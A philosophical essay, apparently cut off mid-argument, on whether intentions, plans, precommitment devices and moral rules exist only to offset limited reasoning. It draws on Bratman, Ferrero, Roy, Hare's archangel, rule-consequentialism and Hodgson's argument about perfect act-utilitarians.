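# Do commitments, plans and rules exist only to make up for limited reasoning?

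## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

In philosophy and economics, "commitment" refers to the ways a person settles now what she will do later. People make plans and keep to them, follow rules even when an exception looks attractive, and sometimes remove their own options. There are two broad explanations of why this is useful. The compensation view holds that commitments, plans and rules exist mainly to make up for limited computation. Thinking takes time and effort, so it helps to decide once and stop deliberating. If so, a much more capable agent would need far fewer of them. The strategic view, familiar from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on conflict, holds that commitment is useful at any level of ability, because other people respond to what someone is bound to do.

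Part of the difficulty in choosing between them is that the word "commitment" covers at least four different things.

### Four kinds of commitment

Someone who decides to attend a meeting this afternoon has formed an intention, a decision that she does not reopen by default. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning into a design for artificial agents. It describes how an intention like hers affects the rest of her thinking. She works out how to get to the meeting, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes she will be there when she arranges other things. A plan is made up of several linked intentions and usually has gaps. For example, she may decide to buy a book on the way but leave the route and the choice of credit card for later.

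A rule is a standing policy for a class of cases, which people follow without judging each case separately. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the example of a government that never bails out flood victims. Under this rule, homeowners get no help even if a river that seldom floods sweeps away their houses and they are not to blame.

A binding device (economists also say "precommitment") is something outside a later choice that removes an option or makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who wants a decent retirement but, each time she could save, prefers one more small indulgence. She signs up for a payroll savings scheme that will start in a month, penalizes withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave.

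Now suppose she signs nothing. Each payday she knows she would rather spend the money, but she pays it in anyway because saving was the best course when she adopted it. She is following a committed policy, which is a disposition to carry out the course that was best at the outset, with no outside device enforcing it. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person can act like this. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that rationality sometimes requires it.

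A commitment, a plan or a rule can exist without the other two. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely. Once he hears them he struggles to get free, so the ropes still hold him when he no longer intends to stay. The woman with the meeting has an intention but nothing that binds her to it, and Bratman and colleagues think she should drop it if something important enough comes up. A government can announce a rule with no law behind it, and the public may then dismiss the announcement as empty talk.

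Intentions and committed policies are harder to tell apart, since neither leaves any trace outside the agent. If she reconsiders and another option now looks better, she will drop a mere intention, but she can stick to a committed policy even while agreeing that the other option looks better. This difference matters a good deal when we suppose that thinking takes no time or effort.

Binding devices also vary in strength. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of their economics, places them on a scale from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed instalment is hard, while a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, because the only penalty for raiding it is some discomfort. A promise to a friend is near the soft end, where devices are not clearly distinct from committed policies.

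### How a perfect reasoner chooses

The standard account of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational agent chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If every euro counts the same, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth €0.

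This account does not count the time and effort that calculation takes. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory, recognized that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for a standard of choice that fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which a person looking for an apartment, for example, decides what counts as good enough and takes the first apartment that meets that standard, without ranking every apartment in the city. The number of possible plans makes a strong case for some such shortcut. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports the philosopher John Pollock's calculation that a week with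 300 decisions and only two options at each allows 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. But working out what should count as "good enough" can be nearly as hard as finding the best option.

Expected utility treats the world as a set of chances, but game theory deals with cases where the outcome also depends on someone else who is reasoning about what to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* starts with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can wait for a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or go after a hare alone. A shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and waiting for the stag alone is worth 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only her own choice. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt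 the stag, and also for both to hunt hares, though hunting hares leaves both worse off.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which leaves them with 1 each when they could have had 2.

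Backward induction is a method for analysing games in which players move in turn. An analyst works out what the player making the last choice would do, then steps back to the choice before it, treating the later one as known. In a story told by the economist Reinhard Selten, a local shopkeeper is considering opening a shop in competition with a chain store. The chain would like to scare him off by threatening a price war. But once he has opened, a price war would earn the chain less than accepting the competition would, so the chain would not start one. The shopkeeper works this out and opens. Game theorists call such a threat empty. The same method yields defection in every round of a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before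 it, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

(Game theorists also use the word "plan" in a way that could mislead. A player's strategy, for them, is a complete contingency plan, a list of what she would do at every point she might reach. Nothing in the list holds her to it. A perfect reasoner can have a strategy in this sense and no commitment at all.)

The last term is advance evaluation, which means judging a policy by its expected result before any of its occasions arise. The alternative is to judge each act when its time comes. The flood rule shows how the two can conflict. Before any flood, a firm policy of no bailouts may well look best, since people who expect no rescue have a reason to build somewhere else or buy insurance. After a flood, the houses have already been built, and helping the victims looks like the right thing to do. Nobody has miscalculated, and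 the officials may care about the same things as before. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, formalized this conflict in economics as time inconsistency. The macroeconomics paper *Time Consistent Institutional Design* traces it to settings in which people's expectations about the future affect what they do now. In those settings, a policymaker has a reason to make promises that it will not be optimal to keep.

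### What "more capable" could mean

A more capable agent might simply compute more, faster and with less effort. Speed matters as well as effort, because the world changes while the agent deliberates, which may undermine her starting assumptions. An unlimited agent here is an imagined agent for which computation takes no effort or time.

An agent with unlimited reasoning can still be ignorant. She can work out a remote digit of π from what she already knows, but not next spring's river level. Bratman and colleagues describe agents who are short of both knowledge and computing resources, and they treat the lack of knowledge as a separate reason for leaving distant plans sketchy. The two limits overlap a little, since a better reasoner can learn more from the same evidence. But the distinction is useful because a lot of writing about rationality removes both limits together. Simon's definition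 mentions information and computation together, and the "economic man" he was arguing against has complete information, perfect foresight and the ability to solve any optimisation problem.

Self-control and stability of preference are distinct from reasoning ability. The woman who fails to save can do the calculations, but she prefers the larger, later reward only while both rewards are far off, and switches to the smaller one when it comes within reach. The article *Behavioral Economics* likewise distinguishes the limited cognitive abilities that constrain problem solving from the "bounded willpower" that leads people to act against their long-run interest. Better reasoning might help her work around this weakness, but it might also help her justify giving in to it.

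Another ability is to bind oneself visibly. The chain store would want to be committed to its price war if the shopkeeper knew about the commitment. But it has no way to fix its own later conduct and make others believe it has done so, and that ability may depend on courts, contracts or reputation as much as on anything inside the agent. Bryan and colleagues leave this sort of case out of their definition of a commitment device, which has to guard against the agent's own failure to follow through and must have no strategic purpose towards others. The definition excludes the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which committed Russia to destroying everything in response to any nuclear attack, solely to deter one. Bryan and colleagues say explicitly that they don't regard such motives as unimportant.

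### The claim and how to test it

Strictly, the compensation view is a claim only about computation. Let *c* measure the resources that thinking requires, and let *B*(*c*) be how much better the agent can expect to do by being committed than by deciding each case when it arrives. The view says that *B*(*c*) falls to zero as *c* does, if information, self-control, binding power and everything else are held fixed.

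The claim about *B* concerns what the benefit tends towards as thinking takes less effort, so it can mostly avoid the dispute over whether an agent with no limits is conceivable. Some philosophers doubt that it is, because every agent anyone has met has a body and finite resources, and a being with every conclusion immediately available might not count as reasoning. Defenders of idealisation answer that physics students learn a lot from frictionless surfaces.

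We also have to measure the benefit of being bound by advance evaluation. At the moment of action, when everyone else's behaviour is fixed, an extra option can't hurt someone who chooses well by her own standards. If we measured the benefit then, being bound would look useless or harmful in every case, and the compensation view would be true by definition.

Evaluating a commitment in advance is more complicated when preferences shift. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training session. Before setting off she thinks the run is worth the pain, but halfway round she doesn't. Her choices alone can't establish which judgment is right, and she may know more about how much the run hurts while she is running. So in cases like this, the size of the commitment's benefit, and even whether there is one, depends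 on whether we use the person's earlier or later valuation.

Two other claims are easy to confuse with the strict one. The first is weaker and says only that *some* of the benefit disappears as thinking gets easier. A defender of the strategic view can accept this, as long as some benefit would remain however easy thinking became. Showing that plans help slow thinkers more than fast ones therefore supports the weaker claim but leaves the strict one open. (The word "mainly" in the compensation view allows for a small remainder of unspecified size.) The second claim is that humans developed these habits because their brains are slow. This historical claim could be true even if plans and rules are now useful for other reasons. It could also be false while the strict claim is true, if people first adopted rules to reassure their neighbours and the rules now do little except save thought.

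The test is to remove one limit, hold the rest fixed, and ask how much commitment still helps. If the saver could compute instantly and effortlessly but felt the same pull towards spending, how much would the payroll scheme still help her? If the chain store had the same ability but no new way of binding itself, would it gain anything from acquiring one afterwards? It also matters who has this ability, since a shopkeeper who has it too may respond differently to a threat.

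Thought experiments and formal models can change one limit at a time. Studies of people mostly can't, because someone who reasons better may also be better informed or more patient. The behaviour can also be ambiguous. A shopper may buy in bulk to save trips to the store, or to commit herself to a plan she expects to be tempted to abandon. As Bryan and colleagues point out, people seek commitment devices to control themselves or to influence others, so we can't tell just from someone's having bound herself which limit, if any, she was making up for.

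## Would an agent with unlimited reasoning need intentions and plans?

Michael Bratman's planning theory ties intentions closely to human limits, but it doesn't rest on those limits alone. He set it out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which describes how plans organise people's activities over time and with one another. Five years later, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he asked why anyone should decide in advance instead of waiting until the time to act.

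Bratman gives two reasons for planning. The first is that people are not "frictionless deliberators", so it helps to do some of the thinking before the moment for action and let the result stand. The second is that plans help people coordinate. For example, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he treats the flight as settled, he can arrange to see an old friend that afternoon and have his spouse meet him when he lands. A later lecture, *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that the same capacity for planning underlies both organising one's own activities over time and acting with a few other people.

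If thinking were free, the friction would be gone. It is much less clear what would happen to the need for coordination.

In their 1988 paper, Bratman and colleagues object to expected utility theory because real agents need time to calculate. They allow that the theory may be a plausible model of an idealised agent with unbounded resources, since perhaps such an agent could calculate at each instant which available course was best. Their concession is hedged, and because their paper is about designing agents with limited resources, they don't say whether the idealised agent would have any use for plans. Still, an agent that works out the best option afresh at every instant has little reason to hold on to an earlier answer, so the concession gives considerable support to the view that plans exist only to make up for limited reasoning.

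### What rethinking costs

Bratman and colleagues make the cost argument through examples, but it is easy to write as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that reopening a plan would change it, *g* the gain if it does, and *c* the cost of reopening it. Then the agent should leave the plan closed when

*p* × *g* < *c*.

One of their examples is a repair robot called Rosie, which is on its way to replace the faulty tube in a video display. When it arrives, it finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind from the one it brought. Suppose there is a 5% chance that comparing the two would lead it to switch, and that switching would be worth 10 units. The expected gain from comparing them is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. If delaying other repairs to make the comparison loses 1 unit, the robot does better to fit the tube it brought. If the delay loses only 0.1 units, the comparison is worth making.

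By the same condition, the agent should reopen a plan once *p* is greater than *c*/*g*. With *g* at 10, that threshold is 10% when *c* is 1, 1% when *c* is 0.1, and 0.1% when *c* is 0.01. The threshold goes to zero as *c* does, and when *c* is exactly zero, any chance of improvement is enough to justify reopening the plan. Such an agent never gains by leaving a plan closed, because she loses nothing by rethinking it even if nothing changes.

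Bratman points out that reopening one intention can be a big job, because people build other plans around it. They have to check each alternative against those plans and work out how to carry it out. Nearly all of this is thinking, which takes an unlimited agent no effort. But changing the plan could still waste a ticket she has already paid for, or inconvenience a friend who is already on his way. These losses come from changing the plan rather than from thinking about changing it, so they reduce the gain *g* and don't belong in *c*. A perfect reasoner will count them and may well stick to her plan, but only because it is still the best option.

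The formula also treats *p* and *g* as known, but working them out may take as much thought as reconsidering the plan. This is why Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habit. Someone who regularly stopped to deliberate about whether to reconsider would get "hopelessly tangled up". In a footnote, Bratman and colleagues consider an agent who is disposed to think about a rival option only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change. Her designer might as well have her switch to the rival whenever she feels disposed to think about it, since she has that disposition only when switching is worthwhile. An agent with unlimited reasoning is in roughly the same position.

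The formula leaves out one benefit of stable plans. If someone knows that her friend rarely reopens lunch plans, she will be more willing to make them and to go out of her way to keep them. Bratman says something similar about a person writing a book, who can justify early sacrifices more easily if she knows that she won't treat every new consideration as an excuse to stop. This benefit comes from the habit as a whole, and it doesn't obviously shrink as *c* does.

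But an unlimited agent might not need the habit to get the benefit. If lunch will still be her best option at noon, a friend who knows her preferences can work that out and rely on her, however often she rethinks. The habit adds something only in the kind of case the strategic view is about, where she would prefer to cancel at the last minute and her friend can see this coming.

### Plans with no gaps

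Roy (2005) argues in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* that the plans of ideal agents are just strategies in the game theorist's sense. His ideal agent can represent any game, however large, and calculate the best strategy without spending time or energy. She also has a complete and consistent ranking of all outcomes and never suffers from weakness of will. She can still be uncertain about facts that are hidden from her in the game.

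As Bratman describes them, plans differ from strategies because they are incomplete and hierarchical, with general intentions (getting a PhD) above more specific ones (choosing a supervisor). Roy thinks neither feature matters for an ideal agent. People leave gaps in their plans because they can't settle every detail in advance, but the ideal agent can. A strategy contains more than she needs, since it includes instructions for positions she will never reach if she follows it. But a leaner plan without those instructions would be no better for her if she has unlimited calculation and storage. The hierarchy leaves room to add details later, which she doesn't need to do. It may also record which aims matter most, but her utilities already do that.

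This seems right about completeness, but it is less clear whether the ideal agent ends up with a commitment. Roy says that plans and strategies share the basic function of controlling what an agent does once she adopts them. That would mean that even ideal agents commit themselves, though their plans are very long.

His own example makes this doubtful. A couple are choosing between a football match and a concert. The woman chooses first, and the man sees her choice before making his. Football together is worth 2 to each of them, the concert together 1, and going separately 0. The man's best strategy is to go wherever she goes, so she chooses football. When his turn comes, he gets the same answer whether he follows his strategy or works out his best move from scratch, so adopting the strategy beforehand made no difference.

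In a version of the example where he prefers the concert, he gets 2 if they go to the concert together and 1 if they go to football together. He would like to have the strategy "concert, whatever she does", because if she believed in it she would choose the concert too. But if she chooses football anyway, he gets 1 by joining her and 0 by going to the concert alone, and having picked a strategy doesn't stop him from joining her. So a strategy isn't a commitment in itself. Adopting one makes no difference if following it is already his best move, and otherwise the strategy is not credible, like the chain store's threat.

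Besides unlimited computation, Roy's ideal agent has perfect self-control and a complete ranking of outcomes, which real people lack. His argument therefore shows less about computation alone than it might seem to, and the complete ranking matters quite a lot.

### Letting an earlier decision stand in for a new one

The philosopher Luca Ferrero most directly answers what happens when deliberation takes no time or effort. In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010), he compares deciding in advance to delegating work. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the train on Friday. On Friday she can treat her memory of the decision as a stand-in for the one she would make if she deliberated again. It gives her what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason to disregard other considerations instead of weighing them.

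Ferrero attaches conditions to this. The agent's thinking on Monday must have been competent and must have reflected what she still cares about on Friday. She must be in no better position to think on Friday than she was on Monday. She must also have reason to expect that deliberating again under conditions as good as Monday's would lead her to the same conclusion. If she has learned something important since Monday, or her values have changed, she should set the decision aside.

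When the conditions do hold, the decision spares her the deliberation and leads her to an action she would have endorsed anyway. Most of this benefit disappears if deliberation takes no effort. Ferrero accepts that if dividing the labour of deliberation is all that matters, an agent with perfect conditions for deliberating at both times could do without future-directed decisions. She could still be a planning agent, taking on long projects and coordinating with her own future conduct even better than people can. She would expect to think the matter through whenever it came up and to reach the same conclusion each time.

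On Ferrero's account, the unlimited agent has plans but doesn't need intentions, if an intention is a decision that she won't reopen by default. I expect many defenders of the compensation view would be happy with that. But his perfect conditions cover information and a clear head as well as free computation, and one of his examples is an agent who knows she is too nervous or unfocused to deliberate properly. Someone who thinks instantly but has forgotten a report she read on Monday, or who panics on Friday, still has good reason to trust the decision she made on Monday. One thing decisions do is preserve what people knew and judged calmly when they made them, and faster thinking wouldn't replace that.

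Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, also argues that deciding in advance does more than save effort, because it makes possible activities whose parts depend on each other across time. If a builder stops before placing the keystone of an arch, she is left with a heap of stones. In a conversation, what someone says now has to fit with what she said ten minutes ago and with where the discussion is going. Throughout such an activity, the agent has to keep the whole activity in mind and expect to go on finding it worthwhile. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do this, since she too would have to lay the stones one at a time.

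The arch, though, seems to require an understanding of the whole structure and a reliable expectation of finishing it. The builder could have both and still reconsider the project before laying each stone, provided the answer was always the same. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* makes a related point, that an agent who expects to go on approving of a project can rely on her own future cooperation without using devices to secure it. Ferrero (2014) raises the possibility that even an intention persists because of a pressure that acts on the agent anew at each moment. If that is right, we can't tell from someone's steady conduct that an earlier decision is holding her to it.

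### Ties and incommensurable options

If two options are equally good, an agent who recalculates won't necessarily reach the same answer each time. She can work out only that neither option is better, and then she has to pick one. She can't work out later which one she picked by calculating again, so her earlier decision seems to contain something that no amount of later thinking could supply.

Ferrero discusses a driver who can take either of two equally good routes to a party and has offered a friend a lift. The friend doesn't care which route she takes but needs to know where to wait. Ferrero denies that her pick binds her, even though she seems to need to commit to a route in advance. Until she calls her friend or reaches the junction where the routes divide, she can forget her pick or change it as often as she likes without being irrational or spoiling the outing. Once she has called,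 she has good reason to take the route she named because her friend will be waiting there, and once she has set off along it, she has good reason to continue because turning back would take too long. In neither case is the reason that she originally picked that route.

A defender of intentions can reply that the agent has to pick an option before she can build on it, and that what she builds then commits her to it. Bratman calls this the snowball effect. Preparations do count against changing course, but they do so by changing which option is best. Suppose each route is worth 10, and she has made preparations for one of them that would reduce the value of switching by 1. Keeping to that route is now worth 10 and switching is worth 9, so she gets the same answer however often she recalculates. This means an unlimited agent can pick, prepare and carry on without refusing to reconsider, so exact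 ties don't seem to be much of a problem for the compensation view.

Incommensurable options are more of a problem. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The usual sign is that a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other, whereas if they were tied, even the smallest improvement would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham can refuse at home, or he can set out and then choose at the foot of the mountain between turning back and obeying. Refusing at home is better than turning back at the mountain, but neither refusal is better or worse than obeying. Abraham can sensibly set out, because obeying is no worse than staying at home. At the mountain he can sensibly turn back, because that is no worse than obeying. The outcome is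 then worse than if he had stayed at home, although each choice made sense when he made it.

Suppose each option is scored on two values that cannot be traded against each other, and one option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Refusing at home scores (10, 2), turning back at the mountain (9, 2) and obeying (2, 10). If Abraham sets out and then turns back, he never picks an option that is worse than another one still open to him, but he ends with (9, 2) when he could have had (10, 2) by refusing at home.

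What he has already invested doesn't solve his problem, although it solved the driver's. Setting out has made refusing less attractive, but not enough to make obeying the better option. More computing power doesn't help either, because he has already compared everything there is to compare.

A perfect reasoner would foresee this before she left home. She could stay there and be sure of (10, 2). But suppose she would rather go through with the other option, which is equally permissible. Then she needs to know that she won't turn back at the mountain, and she can't deduce this from her values, since they permit both turning back and going on. It would help her to be disposed to rule out turning back *because* she passed up something better to get there. That disposition is a committed policy, or close to one, and it would be useful to her even if *c* were zero.

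I think this is the best evidence in this part of the literature against the strict compensation view. It does depend on the options being truly incommensurable. The Encyclopedia also allows for cases where it is merely tempting to treat them that way, and there a better reasoner might find a ranking that other people had missed. Roy's ideal agent can't face Abraham's problem at all, because Roy assumes that she can rank every pair of outcomes. But it would take a separate argument to show that a complete ranking comes with greater computing power. (The case doesn't do much for the strategic view either. Abraham would have the same problem if nobody else ever responded to what he did.)

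### Stable intentions and self-governance

Bratman's 1992 paper offers a theory of when it is reasonable not to reconsider a plan. People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider, so he starts with their habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering. Such a habit is reasonable if, over the long run, it does enough to help someone get what she rationally wants, including the benefits of coordination. Not reconsidering a particular plan is reasonable if it results from a reasonable habit. For example, suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and finds that tickets cost a bit more than she expected. She may reasonably buy one without reconsidering, even if reconsidering would have led her to choose a concert instead.

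Bratman restricts this account by requiring someone to reopen her plan if it is obvious to her that doing so would be worth it and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. He wants to avoid a version of the charge of "rule worship" that critics make against some moral theories. The restriction also separates him from Edward McClennen, who thinks an agent should stick to a useful policy even in such a case. The most famous example is a puzzle about drinking a toxin for money.

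For an unlimited agent, the restriction removes nearly all the benefits of planning that the account describes. Anything she could learn by thinking is already obvious to her, so she has to reopen a plan whenever doing so would be better. When it wouldn't be, she would have kept the plan anyway, so her habits never make a difference. They don't help her coordinate with others either, because if a habit gives way whenever giving way is obviously better, a lunch partner can't learn anything from it that he couldn't have worked out from her preferences.

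Bratman writes about agents with limits. He rejects Donald Davidson's suggestion that an intention is like an interim report, a judgement of what is best given present beliefs. He doesn't conclude that an agent with unlimited reasoning would have little more than interim reports, but I don't see how his account avoids it. The exception is an agent with a special reason to distrust her judgement at the time of action, and that is a limit on something other than computation.

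Bratman thinks the restriction may be unnecessary for someone designing an artificial planner. The designer can build in whichever policy of reconsideration works best over the long run, and she doesn't have to follow it herself when she can see that it gives the wrong answer. Because she evaluates the policy in advance, it can be worth installing even if a reflective agent would struggle to justify following it on every occasion.

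In later work Bratman looked for a justification of planning norms besides their usefulness. In the summary of a lecture series, Bratman (2016) asks why giving plans a special stability is not "a kind of bad faith". In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) says that there are good practical reasons to be a planning agent, but that they don't fully explain why the norms of planning apply in a particular case. He adds that these norms track conditions of self-governance, both at a single moment and over time. Roughly, someone whose plans conflict, or who keeps dropping them for no reason, is not directing her own life. The result is what he calls "modest plan conservatism", a limited presumption in favour of the plans one already has.

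This argument doesn't rest only on an agent's limits, and Bratman's notes connect it to Abraham. If Abraham keeps wavering between two options that he can't rank, his conduct is incoherent over time, and better reasoning wouldn't fix that. So the argument might also apply to an unlimited agent. But Bratman says in a note that the argument takes the capacities for planning and for self-governance over time as given, and isn't meant to support introducing a new basic capacity. At most, then, it shows that an unlimited agent who already made plans would have some reason to keep to them. It doesn't show that an unlimited agent without intentions would be missing anything.

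In a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection of essays, the philosopher Elijah Millgram describes Bratman as treating a few requirements as constitutive of plans. One of them is that an agent needs a special reason to give up a plan once she has adopted it. If this resistance to change is part of what makes something a plan, then an agent who freely reconsiders everything has no plans in Bratman's sense, but it doesn't follow that she is worse off.

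In his notes, Bratman also describes Millgram's essay "Segmented Agency" as a deep challenge to his own view of self-governance. The title suggests one possible argument. If a life can divide into segments with different concerns, it isn't obvious that governing it well means carrying plans from one segment into the next.

Sergio Tenenbaum raises a different doubt, about whether *anyone* needs future-directed intentions. His example in *Rational Powers in Action III: Instrumental Rationality and Indeterminate Ends* is baking a cake while listening to the radio. The baker could always listen for one more millisecond. Each such choice looks rational on its own, but a long enough run of them is not, because the cake never gets made. Since "a good enough cake" and "enough fun" have no precise boundaries, there is no best combination of baking and listening, and the baker has to satisfice, or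 settle for enough of each. Simon explained satisficing by the limits of real organisms, but Tenenbaum says it follows from the structure of such ends and would be rational whatever our cognitive capacities.

He agrees with the compensation view that an unlimited agent could do without intentions, but he thinks the rest of us could too. He also describes a problem that an unlimited agent can't solve by calculating. If she judges every millisecond separately, she will never bake the cake, so she has to judge her conduct over the whole time it takes. It's unclear how different that is from having a plan.

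The most recent criticism comes from reinforcement learning, a computational approach in which agents learn the value of actions from their outcomes. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, disputes Bratman's claim that forming an intention ends deliberation and turns the agent's attention from ends to means. In "model-based" reinforcement learning, an agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, so it can simulate sequences of actions and estimate how well each would turn out. The abstract proposes that planning consists of this kind of simulation. If so, an intention can't come before planning, and the agent selects means and ends together.

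The evidence comes from two-stage tasks, in which the first choice affects which options are likely to be available at the second stage. People's first choices change when experimenters alter those probabilities or the second-stage rewards. This is good evidence that people use a model to look ahead. But it doesn't show that they keep simulating after they have decided, and a series of laboratory choices is a weak test of a plan that someone holds for a month. The proposal may suit an unlimited agent better than it suits people, since she could rerun the whole simulation before every step. But she would still have no answer in Abraham's position, where the simulation correctly predicts two outcomes and her values don't rank them.

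## Would perfectly informed, perfectly rational people need moral rules?

Moral rules pose much the same problem as plans. Most people think they should keep a promise without first working out whether breaking it would do more good. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, find this hard to explain because breaking a promise sometimes does more good than keeping it.

Act-consequentialists hold that an act is right if nothing else the agent could do would have better consequences. Rule-consequentialists hold that it is right if the best code of rules allows it, and the best code is the one that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted it. Utilitarians are consequentialists who add up everyone's welfare and count each person equally. In *Acts or rules?*, Hooker states both theories in terms of expected utility. An act-utilitarian compares the expected utilities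 of the individual acts open to an agent. A rule-utilitarian applies advance evaluation to morality by comparing the expected utilities of entire moral codes, as taught to whole generations, and then telling the agent to follow the best one.

### Hare's archangel

The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to accommodate both theories. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he imagines that he has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford when an old friend arrives from Australia for just one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. Hare has learned to keep promises and to be kind to his friends, and here he can't do both. Principles like these belong to what he calls the intuitive level of moral thinking. They are simple, people learn them growing up, and people feel guilty about breaking them even when that is the right thing to do.

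To settle the conflict, Hare moves to the critical level, where he describes the situation in full and looks for a judgement he could accept whichever person's place he occupied. He argues that this leads to the same judgements an act-utilitarian would make. People also need critical thinking to choose their everyday principles, and the best set is the one that brings their conduct closest to what critical thinking would recommend. Bratman's account of when not to reconsider a plan has a similar two-tier structure.

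Hare then imagines an "archangel" with superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. The archangel takes in every feature of a new situation at once, including the consequences of each option, and sees what to do. He doesn't need the simple principles or good dispositions that guide everyone else. The "prole", at the other extreme, can't think critically at all and has to take his principles from other people. Hare thinks we are all a bit of both.

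Hare's archangel provides the clearest moral version of the compensation view. Delon says in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* that Hare derives the case for relying on simple moral rules from the empirical claim that people are cognitively limited. But computing power is only one of three ways in which the archangel differs from people.

Suppose Hare's archangel could think instantly but lacked superhuman knowledge. Hare's seat belt example suggests the archangel still wouldn't need rules. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, and a driver can't tell which kind she might have, she should wear one. But a fast thinker could work this out afresh every time she got into the car. Her ignorance affects which act is best but gives her no reason to stop calculating.

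Hare says people under stress tend to "cook" their moral thinking to suit themselves. Someone in a tight spot easily persuades himself that a lie will help him a lot and hurt others very little. People need firm dispositions partly to protect them from this human weakness. Greater intelligence might not help, since a clever liar can find better excuses. A fast thinker with human motives would therefore still have a use for rules.

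### Rule worship

J. J. C. Smart, who defended act utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism for and against*, used the term "rule worship" for keeping a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good. He argued that if the point of a rule is to produce good results, there is no reason to keep it when you know that it won't.

Ordinary people have a fairly good reason to keep a rule even when breaking it seems better. They rarely *know* that breaking it would be better. They only feel that it would, often when breaking it would also be convenient. Someone who has been wrong in nine out of ten such cases should distrust the feeling in the tenth. The archangel doesn't have this reason, because he is never wrong. He would have a reason to keep the rule only if it did some good apart from helping him choose the right act.

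Hooker gives five reasons why people would do less good if they calculated the value of every act. They depend on quite different limits.

Hooker's reason closest to the compensation view is that calculating takes time and effort, which may outweigh the improvement it brings. This reason disappears if thinking takes no time or effort. Hooker also says that people often don't know an act's consequences, but the driver example shows that this uncertainty alone doesn't create a need for rules.

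People also make mistakes. An unlimited agent wouldn't make mistakes in arithmetic, but she might still be biased. Hooker's next reason, that people would distrust anyone who calculated all the time, depends on these mistakes too. He says you might worry that incompetence or deep-seated bias would lead such a person to miscalculate and become convinced that killing you would maximise utility. But a correct calculation should worry you too, if you care about your own survival more than an impartial calculator does.

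His last reason is that people could become perfectly impartial only by giving up their special concern for friends and family, which would make them much less happy. Faster thinking wouldn't remove this limit on human affection. However, this reason seems to support having certain attachments more than it supports having rules. A mother who loves her children will sometimes favour them when a stranger needs help more, but she needn't be following a rule when she does.

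The difficulty of teaching a code also matters. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker weighs the burden of getting people to internalise a code against its benefits, which favours short and simple codes. Hare thinks people can't learn principles beyond a certain level of complexity. If learning took no effort, people could learn a version of "keep your promises" with every exception that would improve the results. Hare agrees with the philosopher David Lyons that rule-utilitarianism with unlimited exceptions is in effect act-utilitarianism.

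This seems right if a code matters only because of the acts it picks out. But other people also respond to the code they think someone follows. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether that gives perfect reasoners a use for rules.

### Could perfect utilitarians tell the truth?

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that acting on the principle of trying to do the most good would probably have worse results than following more specific moral rules, "quite independently of the misapplication of that principle". He imagined a society in which everyone is a perfect act-utilitarian and everyone knows it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out the argument in detail. To use one of its examples, suppose a visitor asks a resident whether there is a late train out of the city on Monday evening.

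1. The resident will tell the truth only if doing so has the best consequences.
2. It has the best consequences only if the visitor has reason to believe the answer. If she expects a falsehood, she will act on the opposite of what she hears.
3. So the resident will reliably tell the truth only if he thinks the visitor expects the truth.
4. The visitor knows this. She will expect the truth only if she thinks that the resident thinks she expects it.
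5. Neither expectation can get started without the other, so the visitor has no reason to believe the resident and the resident has no reason to be truthful.

Hodgson makes the same argument about promises. So although his utilitarians make no mistakes, they lose the benefits of exchanging information and making fixed plans, which is a very bad result by their own standards.

The resident and the visitor have two ways to succeed. He can tell the truth and she can believe it, or he can say the opposite of the truth and she can reverse it. Either gets her to the train, and both are equilibria in the game-theoretic sense. But the goal of doing the most good doesn't determine which one they should use.

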